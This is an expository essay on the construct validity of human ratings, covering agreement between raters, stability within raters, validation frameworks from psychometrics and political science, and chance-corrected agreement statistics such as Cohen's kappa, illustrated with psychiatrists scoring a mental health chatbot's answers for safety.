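# Construct validity of human ratings: agreement between raters, stability within raters and fairness across groups

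## What would it mean for ratings to measure something shared?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. Psychologists and educational testers rely on the idea because they measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as depression or skill at mathematics. People often measure such things with ratings, as when teachers grade essays or clinicians score symptoms. AI developers now depend on ratings too, to train chatbots, build filters against unsafe content and compare systems. People who use ratings in these ways assume that the ratings reflect what is being judged more than who judged it.

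Suppose a company wants to know how safe its chatbot is for people in a mental health crisis. It collects 100 of the chatbot's answers, asks three psychiatrists to score each one from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe), and averages the three scores for each answer. One answer gets 4.3, another gets 2.0, and so on. The company could get a similar list of averages even if the psychiatrists had no shared idea of what safety is, so the list alone doesn't show that the scores measure safety.

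Safety is the *construct* here. *Validity*, a chapter in the testing standards of the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies (2014), defines a construct as the concept or characteristic that a test is designed to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) discusses constructs that nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. People have to infer these from things they can observe, and the inference relies on assumptions that may be wrong.

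The chatbot's answers are the *items*, the psychiatrists are the *raters*, and a *rating* is the number that one rater gives one item on one occasion. The *instrument* is everything that turns an item into a rating: the company's definition of safety, the rubric that describes each score, the five-point scale, the choice and training of the psychiatrists, and the rule for averaging. The psychiatrists are part of the instrument because a different panel can produce different numbers from the same answers. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) treats expert judges this way. It says a judge should discriminate (respond differently to different items) and be consistent (respond similarly when the same item comes back). Either is easy to achieve without the other. For example, a psychiatrist who gives every answer a 3 is perfectly consistent, but the ratings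 are useless because they don't distinguish between answers.

### Three places the scores could come from

Perhaps safety is a quality of the answers that every psychiatrist can read, each with some error. Measuring height works like this. Jacobs and Wallach write each reading of a ruler as the person's true height plus an error, and if the ruler is unbiased, the average of many readings closes in on the true height. For the chatbot this gives:

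rating = safety of the answer + error

The experts are then interchangeable, and their disagreements are a nuisance that averaging removes. Call this the *shared quality* account.

Or each psychiatrist may be measuring a stable quality of their own. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate this with two people who judge whether the remark "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One calls it offensive both times they see it, the other calls it inoffensive both times, and neither has made a mistake by their own lights. On this *personal standards* account:

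rating = safety of the answer by this expert's standard + error

An average still exists, but it may correspond to no standard that anybody holds.

The ratings could also be mostly *noise*. An expert who is tired, or who has no settled view of what "safe" means for a chatbot, may give the same answer a 4 today and a 2 next month. The rating then doesn't depend on the answer and is some typical value plus error.

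Telling these accounts apart requires two statistics. *Variance*, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. If an expert gives five answers the ratings 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the mean is 3, the distances are −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and the variance is 0.8. Variances from independent sources add up, so researchers can describe what share of the total comes from the answers and what share comes from the raters or error.

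*Correlation* measures how far two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (one rises as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they move in perfect step). Suppose a second expert rates the same five answers 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1 from the mean. Multiplying the two experts' distances for each answer and adding the products gives 2. Dividing that by the square root of 4 × 2, where 4 and 2 are the experts' sums of squared distances, gives a correlation of 0.71. Correlation ignores overall level, so a psychiatrist's scores correlate perfectly with a colleague's even if they are exactly one point lower on every answer.

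In the invented figures below, two experts rate five answers, and Expert 1 rates them again a month later.

| Source of the ratings | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the two | Expert 1, a month later | Correlation between the experts | Correlation of Expert 1 with own repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared quality | 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 3, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
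| Personal standards | 3, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 3, 3, 2, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Noise | 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4 | 4, 3, 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are identical in every row. The example is contrived, but chance does produce plausible-looking averages when panels are small. If three psychiatrists scored the 100 answers by rolling a five-sided die, about 16 answers would average 4 or more and another 16 would average 2 or less. The company would then have a worthless list of its safest and most dangerous answers.

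A large panel can show that raters share something, but not how much. If ratings are random, or reflect unrelated personal standards, the averages for different items all bunch around the same value when there are many raters. If a large panel's averages stay well apart, then the raters have something in common. *Once More* (Hönekopp, 2006), a study of how people judge faces, gives the example of 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 with each other. Their average scores would still have a reliability of 0.90, meaning that the averages from another 80 judges should correlate with theirs at about that level. Such figures show only that averages over many people are stable, though researchers on attractiveness had been reading them as proof that taste is largely shared.

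### Telling the accounts apart

The obvious check is whether the raters agree with each other. If the psychiatrists are rating the same quality, their ratings will rise and fall together, which will not happen if the ratings reflect personal standards or noise. Researchers can measure agreement with many different coefficients, but all of them require the individual ratings, which the company discards if it keeps only the averages.

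Low agreement is harder to interpret than high agreement. Hönekopp imagines judges whose ratings correlate at 0.40 with one another's and also at 0.40 with their own earlier ratings. These judges agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves, so a shared standard can account for everything stable in their ratings, even though an agreement of 0.40 looks poor. The top row of the table shows the same pattern with higher correlations. If the judges' ratings had instead correlated at 0.90 with their own earlier ratings and still at only 0.40 with each other's, much of what was stable in each judge's ratings would be private to that judge.

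So the raters have to rate some of the same items again. This check of within-rater stability separates personal standards from noise, because a psychiatrist with their own standard will largely reproduce their earlier ratings, unlike one who was guessing. Jacobs and Wallach note that an apparent failure to repeat can reflect a real change in the thing being measured, such as height, since most adults get shorter as they age. Chatbot answers suit this check well because their text doesn't change between readings, which mostly rules out that explanation.

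Few people check whether raters give the same ratings when they rate the same items again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found that 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported this. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed about rating projects doubted that anyone had ever run this check.

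Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, ran a study much like the company's. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to mental health prompts on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session in which they practised with the rubric and discussed their discrepancies. Across all the scales together, only about 27% of the variance in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected differences between the answers, which is too little for the three to have been measuring the same quality with only a little error. The figure ranged from about 30% for how well the chatbot listened to about 9% for whether it was clear about its own limits.

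That leaves personal standards and noise, which the study cannot fully separate because nobody rated anything twice. It collected 8,640 ratings, one per psychiatrist, answer and scale. Noise is still a poor explanation for the disagreement on the scale for the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers and seems to have applied a stable rule, explaining in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement in general comes from different clinical philosophies, but the evidence is thinner for the other scales. The psychiatrists' average scores differed, which pure noise would not produce, but we don't know how much of their disagreement about particular answers would have recurred if they had rated them again a month later.

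Most real ratings are probably mixtures. Chew and colleagues treat a person's standard as a shared standard plus that person's stable deviation from it, so the shared-quality and personal-standards accounts are two ends of a range. In three experiments, Hönekopp found that private taste influenced ratings of faces about as much as shared taste did.

Even when raters agree, they may share a standard that other raters don't. Imagine four psychiatrists, two from each of two schools of thought. Ratings correlate at 0.71 between members of the same school and at 0 between members of different schools. The average correlation over all six pairs is 0.24, and each psychiatrist repeats their own ratings well. Each school has its own shared standard, but these results suggest four personal standards and a weak common one. Only a comparison between the schools would reveal the two standards. If all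 four psychiatrists had come from one school, their ratings would have shown good agreement and no sign of the other standard.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ratings of paintings and other artworks and found that 28% of the raters leaned the opposite way from the population on the range from abstract to figurative. That share was much smaller when a different sample of people judged the same artworks. How far a standard is shared can depend on who the raters are, so an agreement figure from one panel does not necessarily apply to another.

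### Reliable is not the same as right

Agreement between raters and stability within them are both matters of *reliability*, which is whether a measurement would come out the same if repeated with another rater or on another day. *Validity* is whether it measures the intended thing. According to the National Research Council's *Tests as Measurements* (1999), reliability establishes that something is being measured consistently, and validity concerns what that something is.

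Ratings can be consistent without measuring what they are meant to measure. Suppose that all three psychiatrists, hurrying through the 100 answers, give a 5 to any answer that includes a crisis helpline and a 2 to any that does not. They will agree almost perfectly. They will repeat their ratings next month, and psychiatrists from another school who use the same shortcut will match them. But the ratings measure only whether an answer includes a helpline, so an answer that encourages someone's delusions still gets a 5 if it includes one.

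Raters could plausibly share an error. The chapter *Validity* warns that judges who score the content of an essay may respond to the handwriting, and Harvey and colleagues warn that raters can agree while they all misread the concept in the same way. Averaging does not remove an error that everybody shares. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating websites, which both men and women exaggerate, men more often and by more. Someone who adds five centimetres this week will probably add five next week, and the average of a thousand such reports is still too high.

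Validity requires some reliability. Ratings that are pure noise measure nothing, so they cannot be valid for any purpose, and heavy noise limits how closely single ratings can track safety or anything else. Reliability is therefore worth checking early, but it cannot show what the ratings measure. Researchers gather other evidence for that, using validation frameworks such as the one Jacobs and Wallach drew from political science, education and psychology. Validity also depends on how the ratings are used. The helpline ratings might be valid as a record of whether the chatbot follows a company rule about helplines.

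### What the word "expert" assumes

A company pays for psychiatrists rather than asking passers-by because it expects their training to have given them a common standard. That expectation makes safety an expert construct in this example. If it holds, the shared quality account is roughly true and a few experts are enough. Whether it holds is an empirical question, and the record in psychiatry is mixed. Jafari and colleagues cite the field trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, where agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those clinicians were assessing patients, whereas the psychiatrists in Jafari's own study were rating a few lines of text from a machine, which their training may never have covered.

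Choosing experts is also somewhat circular. Weiss and colleagues warn against equating experience with expertise, and where no correct answers exist, people have often used consensus as a substitute for correctness, although people may agree on poor answers. Still, when Weiss and colleagues had students do mental arithmetic and putt golf balls, tasks with known right answers, ranking the students by their closeness to the group's average response gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. That is encouraging for tasks in which the group is broadly competent, but psychiatrists' competence at judging a chatbot is in doubt.

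Training the panel together does not remove the doubt. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines the calibration of scorers as the procedures by which they reach a desired level of agreement. Panel members who agree after calibration may have brought a common standard from medical school, or they may have learned one from the person who ran the calibration session.

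## What do the construct-validation frameworks ask for?

If a calibration session can produce agreement by itself, the company needs other evidence that its scores measure safety, but it has no answer key to check them against. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association spent four years deciding what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main new idea in their own paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

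### A network of predictions

Testers often validated a test by correlating it with a criterion, the outcome they cared about. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle can later check whether those who did well on it also did well at work. This approach fails when nobody accepts any outcome as an adequate measure of the quality being tested. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the difficulty with a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to answer the critic who says it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too.

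The psychologist then has to look for facts that the two explanations predict differently. In the example, the test also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a person is and at 0.68 with another anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, so ambition now looks like a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observable facts a *nomological network*. Validating a test means using the network to predict how the scores should behave, and then checking whether they do. If the psychiatrists' scores measure safety, for instance, adding a sentence that encourages a delusion to a good answer should lower its score, while changing only the greeting should not.

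In this scheme, expert judgement is one more fallible measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The test treats counting the dots in a drawing as a sign of rigidity. The psychiatrist has rated one easygoing patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign as that. A test can also come to be trusted more than the judgements first used to check it. Early intelligence tests earned trust because they agreed with schoolteachers, but by 1955 psychologists would believe a high score over the complaints of three teachers.

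People also have to mean the same thing by the construct. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Two schools of psychiatrists with different ideas of safety would have the same problem, and no amount of data would settle their disagreement.

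The 1955 paper treats agreement, stability and group differences as evidence about validity. Differences between examiners limit how valid a test can be. Stability over time may count for or against validity, depending on the theory. A measure of mood, for example, ought to change. A difference between groups may be what the theory predicts. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes to the church, but a perfect split would cast doubt on the scale because the two groups ought to overlap.

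Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and show how to put rough bounds on it. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is irrelevant, and at most 84% reflects creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on laboratory puzzles that call for some creativity, the lower bound is 0.60² = 36%, though this is tentative because the test and the puzzles might share something besides creativity. The range is wide, but more studies could narrow it. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists have done this work, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

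The committee had listed four types of validity, and researchers too often assumed that any one type was enough. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, was among those who argued that the types are different kinds of evidence for a single argument about what a score means. He held that this argument must also cover the consequences of using the score. Some researchers still resist combining the types in this way. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which offers a framework for evaluating AI, does not place every kind of validity under construct validity.

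### Disputes about words and disputes about scores

Political scientists often disagree about what their central terms mean, which makes it hard to say whether a score is wrong. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, tried to separate disputes about meaning from errors in scoring by distinguishing four levels. The *background concept* is everything people associate with a word such as "democracy". A researcher chooses one explicit meaning from it, the *systematized concept*, then picks *indicators* that show how far a country fits that meaning, and uses them to give each country a *score*.

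Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 out of 10 for democracy in the 1990s, and a critic calls the score wrong. The critic may think the indicators misjudge Mexico by the index's own definition, or may reject the definition itself, perhaps because it covers elections but not economic equality. Adcock and Collier count only the first complaint as a question of validity. A score can be right under one definition of democracy and wrong under another, so asking whether it is valid makes sense only after the definition is fixed.

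Researchers can still revise the definition after seeing the scores. Some Latin American countries scored as democracies under definitions that mentioned only procedures, because they held fairly free elections, even though their armed forces kept much of the real power. Scholars therefore added a requirement that elected governments be able to govern. A company might likewise revise its definition of safety after seeing that its rubric gives high safety scores to answers that its psychiatrists find alarming.

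### The seven aspects of Jacobs and Wallach

Jacobs and Wallach brought these traditions to computer science, where, they say, people tend to confuse a construct with the number used to measure it. To avoid this, they start with a *measurement model*, an explicit statement of how the unobservable construct relates to the data. If researchers use income to measure socioeconomic status, they assume that status depends on income alone and that they have recorded income correctly. The first assumption is wrong for a wealthy artist who earns little, and the second was wrong in the British benefits system, which could count two monthly wages, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as one month's income.

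When the company averages its ratings, it uses the shared quality account as its model. It makes three assumptions that could each be false: that a psychiatrist can judge safety from one answer without the rest of the conversation, that the step from 1 to 2 represents the same difference in safety as the step from 4 to 5, and that the psychiatrists' errors cancel out.

To assess reliability, Jacobs and Wallach ask whether similar inputs give similar outputs. They include only test-retest reliability, which in a rating exercise is within-rater stability. In one of their examples, a statistical model scored Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teachers rarely improve that fast, so the model was probably measuring something other than his effectiveness.

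Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. *Face validity* is whether the measurements look plausible. A psychiatrist from outside the panel could check this by reading the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring answers. The check is subjective and passing it proves little, but if one of the top ten answers tells a patient to stop taking their medication, the company can reject the scores without further checks.

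*Content validity* is whether the instrument captures the whole of the construct and nothing else. It has three parts:

- *Contestedness* is whether people understand the construct in conflicting ways. Some research traditions refuse to measure a contested construct until everyone settles on one meaning. Jacobs and Wallach require only that researchers state which meaning they are using, because many of the things people want to measure are contested.
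- *Substantive validity* is whether the instrument includes the observable features that belong to the construct, and only those. A safety rubric that rewards good grammar fails on this count, as does one that never mentions delusions.
- *Structural validity* is whether the instrument combines those features in the right way. Suppose the company averages separate scores for warmth and for accuracy about drug doses. A very warm answer that recommends a lethal dose would then get a middling score, when it ought to get the lowest.

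*Convergent validity* is whether the measurements correlate with other measurements of the same construct, such as the scores of an experienced crisis team. The other measurements need to be good themselves. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS counts new arrests as reoffending, so its scores would probably correlate with those of any other tool that relies on arrests, and the correlation would hide the difference between arrests and crimes. Similarly, agreement with a second panel that also looks only for a crisis helpline would falsely reassure the company.

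*Discriminant validity* is whether the measurements avoid capturing other constructs. Safety scores that correlate strongly with answer length would be suspect, unless longer answers really are safer. Jacobs and Wallach's main example comes from a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that picks patients for extra medical care. The software used a patient's future costs as a stand-in for need, and only 18% of the patients it picked were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower for the same level of need.

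*Predictive validity* is whether the measurements predict things that are related to the construct but not included in the instrument. The company might check whether users who received high-scoring answers were more likely to contact a doctor. *Hypothesis validity* is whether the measurements support substantial claims about the construct that people already have reason to believe. For example, psychiatrists might expect a chatbot to give less safe answers to people who hide their distress than to people who state it openly. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the distinction between the two is blurred, and some traditions merge them.

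The last aspect, *consequential validity*, comes from Messick and concerns the consequences of using the measurements. When school districts judged teachers by pupils' test results, teachers began to teach to the test. If the company rewards its developers for high safety scores and the psychiatrists favour answers with a helpline, the model's answers will soon include a helpline whether or not the user needs one. Jacobs and Wallach hold that people should not use measurements where the consequences would compromise values they want to uphold.

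Jacobs and Wallach treat consequences as part of validity because measurements also change how people understand the construct. After a few years of helpline scores, the company's staff may come to think of safety as the presence of a helpline. This is a good reason to study consequences, but a thermometer is no less accurate when somebody uses it badly. The company will probably learn more if it records consequences separately from evidence about accuracy. Otherwise it could not tell a bad measure of safety from a good measure used badly.

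### The test they left out

Jacobs and Wallach leave agreement between raters out of their account of reliability, explaining in a footnote that it matters for qualitative methods but is "less immediately relevant when using quantitative methods". This is reasonable for their examples, which are mostly formulas. COMPAS, for instance, calculates a score from records and interview answers, so there is no second rater who could score the same inputs differently.

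The distinction between qualitative and quantitative work doesn't remove the problem when the instrument is a panel of people. The psychiatrists' ratings are numbers, and the company analyses them with quantitative methods, but a person produced each one by reading and judging. Jacobs and Wallach's own question about reliability leads to the same conclusion, because if two psychiatrists read identical text and give it a 2 and a 5, identical inputs have produced different outputs.

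Retesting cannot substitute for this check, because raters with unrelated personal standards would pass a retest. Their average would also be stable as long as the panel stayed the same, so the problem would appear only when the company replaced a rater.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges of text, presents Jacobs and Wallach's framework with reliability defined as test-retest reliability, so it also leaves out agreement between raters. People who work with human ratings have to take that test from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, where Cronbach and Meehl had already cited differences between examiners as a limit on validity. Harvey and colleagues, who treat data annotation as a form of measurement, keep agreement as one indicator of reliability and ask for separate evidence of validity.

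### From a definition to a mark on the page

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Wallach, Desai, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) adapt Adcock and Collier's scheme to the evaluation of generative AI. They keep the background concept and the systematized concept, and call the lower two levels measurement instruments and measurements. Four processes connect the levels. *Systematization* turns the background concept into an explicit definition, *operationalization* turns the definition into instruments, *application* uses the instruments to produce measurements, and *interrogation* examines whether the results are valid.

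Their running example is measuring how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. "Demeaning" is the background concept, and people understand it in many ways. To systematize it, a team chooses which social groups to consider and which linguistic patterns count as demeaning them. Each pattern serves as an indicator. The team then operationalizes the definition, for instance by writing guidelines, training annotators to spot the patterns and deciding to add up the marks. In the application stage, the annotators mark a sample of outputs.

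The choice of sample affects what the result means. Outputs from ordinary conversations show what a typical user is likely to see, while outputs produced when people deliberately provoke the system are more useful for building filters. If the company with the mental health chatbot sampled 100 everyday answers, a high average rating would be little evidence of how the chatbot responds to someone who is actively suicidal.

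During interrogation, the team examines its work through a set of lenses. The version that Wallach and colleagues posted in February 2025 has seven, with the same names as Jacobs and Wallach's seven aspects, and none is for reliability. A team can now apply the lenses to its definition as well as its instruments. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), used them only for disputes about instruments.

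Content validity can fail in the definition of a concept or in its measurement. People from the social groups in question might point out that the definition omits an important pattern, such as calling disabled people "inspirational". That is a fault in the systematized concept, and annotators could follow their guidelines perfectly without revealing it. An auditor might instead find a software bug that leaves one indicator out of the total, which would make the measurements wrong even if the definition were excellent.

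Wallach and colleagues include arguments about the background concept in the study of validity, as a separate stage, whereas Adcock and Collier leave them out. Wallach and colleagues' version suits a company better, because the company's customers will read "safe" in the ordinary way, whatever its rubric says.

According to Wallach and colleagues, many AI researchers skip systematization and go straight from a loose idea to an instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models stereotype people. Both tests rely on crowdworkers, who were given only broad definitions of a stereotype. The workers had to fill in the rest themselves, and they may have differed over whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Even careful workers can bring personal standards into their ratings this way.

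### Where a failed test points

The frameworks help most when ratings fail one of the three tests, because the same failure can start at different levels.

| What goes wrong | Possible fault in the definition | Possible fault in the instrument or its use |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree with each other | It allows several readings, or some raters reject it and use their own | The rubric is unclear, or some raters had too little training |
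| Raters do not repeat their own ratings | It is too vague to settle borderline items | The scale has more points than raters can tell apart, or the sessions are too long |
| Ratings mean different things for different groups | It adopts one group's view of a contested concept | The rubric rewards something irrelevant, such as a formal style |

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, one of the three psychiatrists wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI. More training in how to use the scale would not resolve this psychiatrist's disagreement with the other two. Somebody has to decide whether being clear about the chatbot's limits requires an explicit statement. If it does, the other two were too generous, and if it doesn't, this one was too strict. The ratings cannot show which, because the answer depends on what the company wants to measure.

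Sorting disputes in this way also affects who should take part in them. Patients and clinicians can say whether a definition of safety leaves out something important, but they would struggle to contribute to an argument about how to weight the raters. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar complaint about research on fair algorithms, where a disagreement about values looked like a technical dispute over definitions of group fairness, and the mathematics made it hard for the people affected to take part.

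In practice, it is often difficult to tell whether a check failed because of the instrument or the definition. Cronbach and Meehl observed that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate, the fault could lie in either test or in the construct. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating a failed check with a different instrument that uses the same definition. If the new instrument passes, the definition was probably sound and the old instrument faulty. If it fails too, the problem is more likely to be the definition, although both instruments could be bad.

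Tests of agreement, stability and fairness don't examine the definition that raters apply. The lay summary of *Position*, for example, mentions definitions of "memorization" by AI systems that don't match the ones most relevant to copyright infringement. Even if raters applied such a definition with perfect agreement and stability, their ratings would be of little use to a court.

### How much validity is enough?

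Wallach and colleagues reply to several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current evaluations work well enough and everybody uses them. They reply that "well enough" is no longer sufficient now that people use these systems in so many real settings. Another objection is that evaluating software isn't social science. They reply that people use generative AI for subjective, human tasks, so concepts such as harm or stereotyping depend on social context, whether a person or a machine produces the text.

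Some practitioners say they already check their instruments against labelled data, which Wallach and colleagues consider a single, very narrow form of validity. This check is even weaker for human ratings, because the labels are usually other people's ratings. For example, a company that validates its psychiatrists against the labels of three earlier psychiatrists has done another study of agreement between raters.

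Wallach and colleagues accept that getting the field to adopt their framework will take a lot of work. They say a team can use it without consulting social scientists, though consulting some would be wise when the stakes are high. They defend the effort with examples from computing, such as IBM's System/360, whose designers separated the computer's logical structure from its physical construction. The comparison makes it plausible that separating definitions from instruments would help, but it is not evidence that evaluations built this way turn out better. Wallach and colleagues offer worked examples and arguments, but they don't test the framework against ordinary practice. They also say that it is not a panacea and that better measurement does not automatically lead to better policy.

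The framework doesn't set a threshold for validity either. Wallach and colleagues say that deciding what "sufficiently valid" means is one of the trickiest parts of interrogation and that there are no definitive answers. They recommend a higher standard of evidence for high-stakes uses, and they want anyone who publishes measurements to also describe the definition, the instruments and the checks. *Measurement to Meaning* adds that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement. The company needs very little evidence to say that three psychiatrists, using its rubric, gave these 100 answers an average of 4.1, but much more to advertise the chatbot as safe for people in crisis.

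## Do different raters give the same rating?

Before the company claims anything about its chatbot's safety, it should find out whether another psychiatrist would have given the same ratings. Two people separately marking 100 answers as safe or unsafe could agree on 90 of them without reading any, so 90% agreement between two psychiatrists is not necessarily strong.

### Correcting for chance

Two raters who toss coins to mark answers as safe or unsafe will agree on about half of them. If they choose at random among three categories, "safe", "unsafe" and "unclear", they will agree on about a third. Percentage agreement therefore depends on the number of categories. It also depends on how common each category is, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), a survey of ways to measure agreement. Two raters who each mark a random 95% of the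 answers as safe will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of them.

In an extreme case described by Artstein, annotators search a text of over 19,000 words and symbols for the roughly 200 that report the renaming of a gene. If two annotators each marked 200 with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text.

*Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Call the observed agreement Ao and the agreement expected by chance Ae. The raters could have beaten chance by at most 1 − Ae, and they did beat it by Ao − Ae. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

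kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse. To calculate Ae, Cohen assumed that each rater uses each label at their own rate, regardless of the item. If both psychiatrists mark half of the answers as safe, they will both say "safe" by chance for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of answers and "unsafe" for another 25%, so Ae is 0.50. With 90% observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

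If each psychiatrist marks 90 of the 100 answers as safe, Ae becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

| Batch of 100 answers | Both mark safe | Both mark unsafe | Only the first marks safe | Only the second marks safe | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Mostly safe | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

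### When almost every item is the same

Kappa is much lower in one batch even though the psychiatrists disagree ten times in each. Feinstein and Cicchetti called this a paradox in 1990, and it occurs in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses examiners who rated 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no" and agreed on 53. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of those 53 were "yes". If the agreed ratings had been 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa would have been 0.77.

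Some statisticians see this as a defect and have proposed replacements. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa in effect fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two categories, so it is 0.80 for both batches. Gwet's AC1 is 0.80 for the mixed batch and rises to 0.88 for the mostly safe one. Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, although raters presumably made most of them for a reason. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* discusses this objection.

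Artstein and Poesio think the drop is justified because reliable raters have to be able to tell the categories apart. When nearly everything is safe, raters can agree simply by marking everything safe, so they need to be tested on whether they mark the same answers as unsafe. In the mostly safe batch, each psychiatrist marked ten answers as unsafe, but they agreed on only five. When one category is rare, kappa is always close to the fraction of ratings in that category that match, here 5/10. AC1 can fail to reflect this kind of disagreement at all. In one of the tables compared in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, the raters agreed only on cases in one category, and AC1 stayed close to the percentage agreement while kappa was negative.

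The same two psychiatrists could have produced the figures for both batches. Suppose each judges 94.7% of answers correctly, whether the answer is safe or unsafe, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will produce the figures for the mixed batch if 50 of its 100 answers are unsafe, and the figures for the mostly safe batch if about five are. Although they are equally skilled in both, each will mark about ten answers in the mostly safe batch as unsafe and be wrong about five of those, because an error rate of 5.3% causes that many false alarms among 95 safe answers.

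The drop in kappa therefore accurately reflects the ratings of that batch, but it is misleading about the psychiatrists' skill. If the company uses one psychiatrist's marks to find unsafe answers, half of the answers marked unsafe will actually be safe, which is not apparent from an AC1 of 0.88. If the company only wants to know how often a mark is correct, kappa is the wrong figure, since about 95% of the marks are correct. The company should publish the full table next to kappa, and it should include more unsafe answers to learn about the psychiatrists' skill.

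### Partial credit, larger panels and missing ratings

The company's real scale runs from 1 to 5, and ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa*, which Cohen added in 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a cost:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

In a weighted kappa, a gap of two points between raters counts twice as much as a gap of one if the weights are linear, and four times as much if they are quadratic. The choice can change the result a great deal, so researchers who report a weighted kappa need to say which weights they used. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed the judgements of two neurologists who sorted 149 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class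 for 43% of the patients and were no more than one class apart for 86%. Their ratings give an unweighted kappa of 0.21, a linear weighted kappa of 0.38 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.52.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to larger panels by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two psychiatrists mark an answer safe and a third marks it unsafe, one of the three pairs agrees, so the agreement on that answer is 0.33. The observed agreement is the average over all answers. Fleiss estimated chance agreement by pooling everybody's ratings, so his coefficient generalises the older Scott's pi, despite being called kappa.

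Pooling makes sense if the company will later hire other psychiatrists. Cohen's kappa instead calculates chance agreement from each rater's own habits, so two raters who differ in how often they mark answers unsafe get a higher score than they would with pooling. Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled version, Scott's pi, for judging whether other raters could reproduce the ratings, though the two scores are usually close. In one of their examples, pi is 0.341 and kappa is 0.348.

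Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the categories and needs the same number of ratings for every item. *Krippendorff's alpha* has neither limitation. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

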